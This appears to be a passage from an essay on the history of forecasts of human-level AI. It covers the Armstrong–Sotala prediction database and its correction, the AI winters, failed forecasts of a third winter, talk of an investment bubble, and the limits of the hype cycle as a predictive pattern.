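*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers many more people than the few famous ones discussed so far. It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which two researchers had assembled for MIRI. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range, and counted a whole survey as one prediction.

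They tested two popular beliefs. The first is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this: among 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The second is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, close enough to matter but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. The predictions fit this belief better. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They concluded that experts' predictions were no different from those of non-experts.

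That conclusion rested on a mistake. Katja Grace noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording *how* each person had reached a prediction, and read "expert authority" as "expert". Kurzweil, Brooks, Good and others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts, because they had given reasons for some predictions and relied on their own authority for others. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about what the data meant. He added that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published the data.

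Armstrong then repeated the count for each group. The table shows his shares alongside the medians that AI Impacts (2015) calculated from its own edited version of the data. The medians cover predictions made since 2000 and are based on the year by which each person implied that human-level AI was more likely than not.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years | Median date since 2000 |
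|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The medians differ a good deal between groups, although the last two come from only six people each. Researchers who worked on AGI gave dates close to those of futurists and 18 years earlier than those of other AI researchers. This supports Walsh's objection to the AGI conference-goers in Bostrom's survey.

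After the correction, the forecasts still cluster at 15 to 25 years, but the pattern is weaker than its fame suggests. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the individual forecasts by origin and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The data include only three forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s, so they can't show that forecasters in every decade expected AI in about twenty years.

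At least one forecaster, I. J. Good, pushed back his predicted date. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected an intelligence explosion in 1978, 16 years away, but by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, 24 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much like the rest, and took this as a sign that newer forecasts were no better. The comparison is unfair because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it had given an earlier date, so the failures were bound to include many short forecasts. A 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2060 might be just as wrong, but nobody could know yet.

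AI Impacts also found that surveys tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, presumably because people with exciting news are more eager to publish it. Anyone who knew the field only from public predictions would have thought researchers more optimistic than they were.

### What researchers in the 2010s took from this

Many of the people who answered Musk and Hawking had lived through the second AI winter or studied under someone who had. In 2013 LeCun wrote that hype had killed AI four times in five decades and had to stop. In December 2019 Eric Jang, then a robotics researcher at Google, posted *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* on his blog. The post remarks that much of the 1984 transcript could have come from the present. It quotes Waldrop's complaint that the public did not distinguish AI from computers in general and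 simply worried about very clever machines.

Galanos, whose 2019 paper on outside experts came up earlier, examined this memory in a 2023 doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. It combines documents from the earlier booms with interviews of 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly conducted from 2017 to 2019. The specialists were wary of promises like those that had preceded the winters, even though the new excitement was helping to pay for their work. Specialists like these had a reason to play down talk of superintelligence whether or not it was true, because they expected to suffer when the public was disappointed, so their public reassurances are weaker evidence of their beliefs. This motive should have mattered less in anonymous surveys, where respondents still gave dates decades away.

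In *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, a 2015 review for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the historian Edward Geist argued that Bostrom's superintelligence revived an idea that AI researchers had tried and abandoned. The field's pioneers had also believed in general reasoning power that could be applied to any problem. They ran into the combinatorial explosion and found that useful programs needed large amounts of knowledge about their subject, which reasoning alone could not supply.

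Geist was right that a machine can't work out facts it has no means of observing, and Chollet's point about bottlenecks is the same. But researchers in the 1970s had to enter knowledge by hand, rule by rule, while language models have since learned it from trillions of words of text. History showed that one way of building general intelligence had failed. In his first chapter, Bostrom covers the AI winters and says that the expected date of human-level AI had receded by about a year every year. He took this as a reason to doubt the predicted dates, but not the possibility of human-level AI.

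Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, compared scepticism about superintelligence with doubt about the science on tobacco and climate change, which companies had paid to spread because the science threatened their profits. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), he wrote that scepticism about superintelligence had so far been mostly honest, but that AI companies could one day have the same motive and the money to act on it. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (also 2018), he recommended acting before false claims spread, because they are hard to correct afterwards.

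The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because studies had already linked smoking to cancer when the cigarette companies were spreading doubt, while in 2018 nobody had comparable evidence about superintelligence. A sceptic paid by an AI company could still be right. Baum's institute also depends on donors who worry about catastrophes, so his side had a financial interest too.

Those interests became more obvious later. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) accuses the AI industry of profiting from speculation about superintelligence, and says that institutes studying the hazards help spread this speculation. The essay is a polemic, and wrongly attributes to Bostrom the claim that any intelligent being will try to dominate others. But the charge that alarm can be good for business is plausible. In October 2023, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were playing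 up the risk of extinction to get regulation that would hurt smaller competitors.

OpenAI had publicly presented its openness as a matter of principle, but recruitment mattered too. In a private email of January 2016, which OpenAI released eight years later, Sutskever wrote that sharing all its research was the right strategy for the time being because it helped attract staff.

Nearly everyone in the dispute over superintelligence had something to gain from one answer or the other, and companies could gain from either. A sceptic at a technology company might want to avoid regulation, a professor might fear another AI winter, a safety researcher might need grants, and a laboratory might need capital.

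### The winter that people forecast in 2018–2020

In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher in San Diego, published an essay called *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. He thought leading researchers had become quieter on Twitter, and he used OpenAI's figures on computing power to argue that image-recognition networks no longer gained much from extra computation. His main example was self-driving cars, one of which had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March. He expected disappointment with them to undermine confidence in deep learning as a whole. He gave no date, and compared the coming winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to time.

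In January 2020 the BBC asked whether the field was about to enter an AI winter, and reported that researchers thought the hype was cooling and current methods had limits. In May 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3.

Piekniewski's forecast gave no date, so it can't be fully disproved, but parts of it can be checked. He was right about self-driving cars. Uber gave up its programme in 2020, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise taxis in 2024. Waymo carried on and now runs a working service, though much later than the industry had promised.

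He wrongly expected this failure to spread to the rest of the field. He was also wrong about scale, at least outside image recognition, because larger language models trained on more text kept improving. If a winter means a collapse in funding and interest, none had begun by late 2026.

Private investment in AI had one bad year, 2022, when it fell by about 27% to $92 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index. ChatGPT appeared that November. By 2024 total corporate investment, a broader measure that includes mergers, had reached $252 billion, about 13 times the figure for 2014. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, sold $3 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2020 and $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Spending kept rising in 2026, while AI systems moved from writing plausible paragraphs to writing working programs and proving theorems.

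### A bubble and a winter are different things

The investment has led to talk of a bubble, in which prices rise above what future profits will justify. In August 2025 Altman said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he also called it the most important thing to happen in a very long time. That October the Bank of England warned of a growing risk of a sharp fall in share prices, and mentioned companies focused on AI.

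The case rests partly on the gap between AI companies' revenue and their costs. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion. Its revenue grew to a rate of $10 billion a year by June 2025, but its commitments to buy computing power grew faster. The consulting firm Bain estimated in 2025 that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for enough computing power to meet expected demand, and would fall $800 billion short.

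Critics also distrust the way money circulates. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips. Such a deal can make demand look stronger than it is, because the supplier is helping its customer pay. Many buyers also had little to show for their spending. A much-quoted MIT report of 2025 found that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return from generative AI, though its sample was small and it counted only quick effects on profit.

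All this bears on whether investors will get their money back, but it is very weak evidence about how close superintelligence is. Share prices in internet companies collapsed in 2000, yet internet use grew every year afterwards. Expert systems kept working in factories after the companies that sold the specialised computers had failed. A crash could still slow AI down, because only a few investors can now provide the money to train the largest models, so the field depends on investors' confidence more than it did in 1973 or 1987.

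### Is the hype cycle a regularity?

People who expect a third AI winter often cite the hype cycle. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, drew it in 1995 as a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises slowly to a plateau as people learn what a technology is good for. Gartner's analysts have used their judgement to place technologies on the curve every year since.

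The pattern is uncommon. Michael Mullany, an investor, went through Gartner's charts for 2000 to 2016 and found that more than 50 technologies appeared in only one year. Only a handful followed the curve even roughly as expected. In August 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Someone who knows only that a technology is exciting can't use the curve to predict what will happen to it next.

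AI has had only two winters, and they had little in common. Historians disagree about when the first began and whether it was widespread. It came after some researchers had promised human-level machines, and governments were responsible for much of the cut in spending. The second came after companies had bought too many narrow programs, and much of the drop in spending came from customers. Two cases with different causes are a poor basis for predicting a third.

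The failures do support a more modest rule, that a confident date for human-level AI deserves little trust. Brooks drew that lesson when he put the overestimation of new technology first on his list of errors. However, until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts of its arrival that can fail are those that put it too early. A forecast that it will arrive by 1980 fails in 1980, but one that it is centuries away could be far too pessimistic without anyone being able to show it yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of such forecasting.

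Narrower forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Simon's date for chess was too early, and the date researchers gave in 2016 for contest mathematics was too late.

Pessimism has also harmed the field. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things. The proofs were correct, but funders lost interest in all neural networks, not just simple ones, and almost stopped paying for research on them. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio spent much of their careers on a method that most of their colleagues had dismissed.

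Some of the pioneers responded to their failures by widening their estimates. In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", in that order. He estimated that it would take between five and 500 years, which amounted to admitting that nobody knew.
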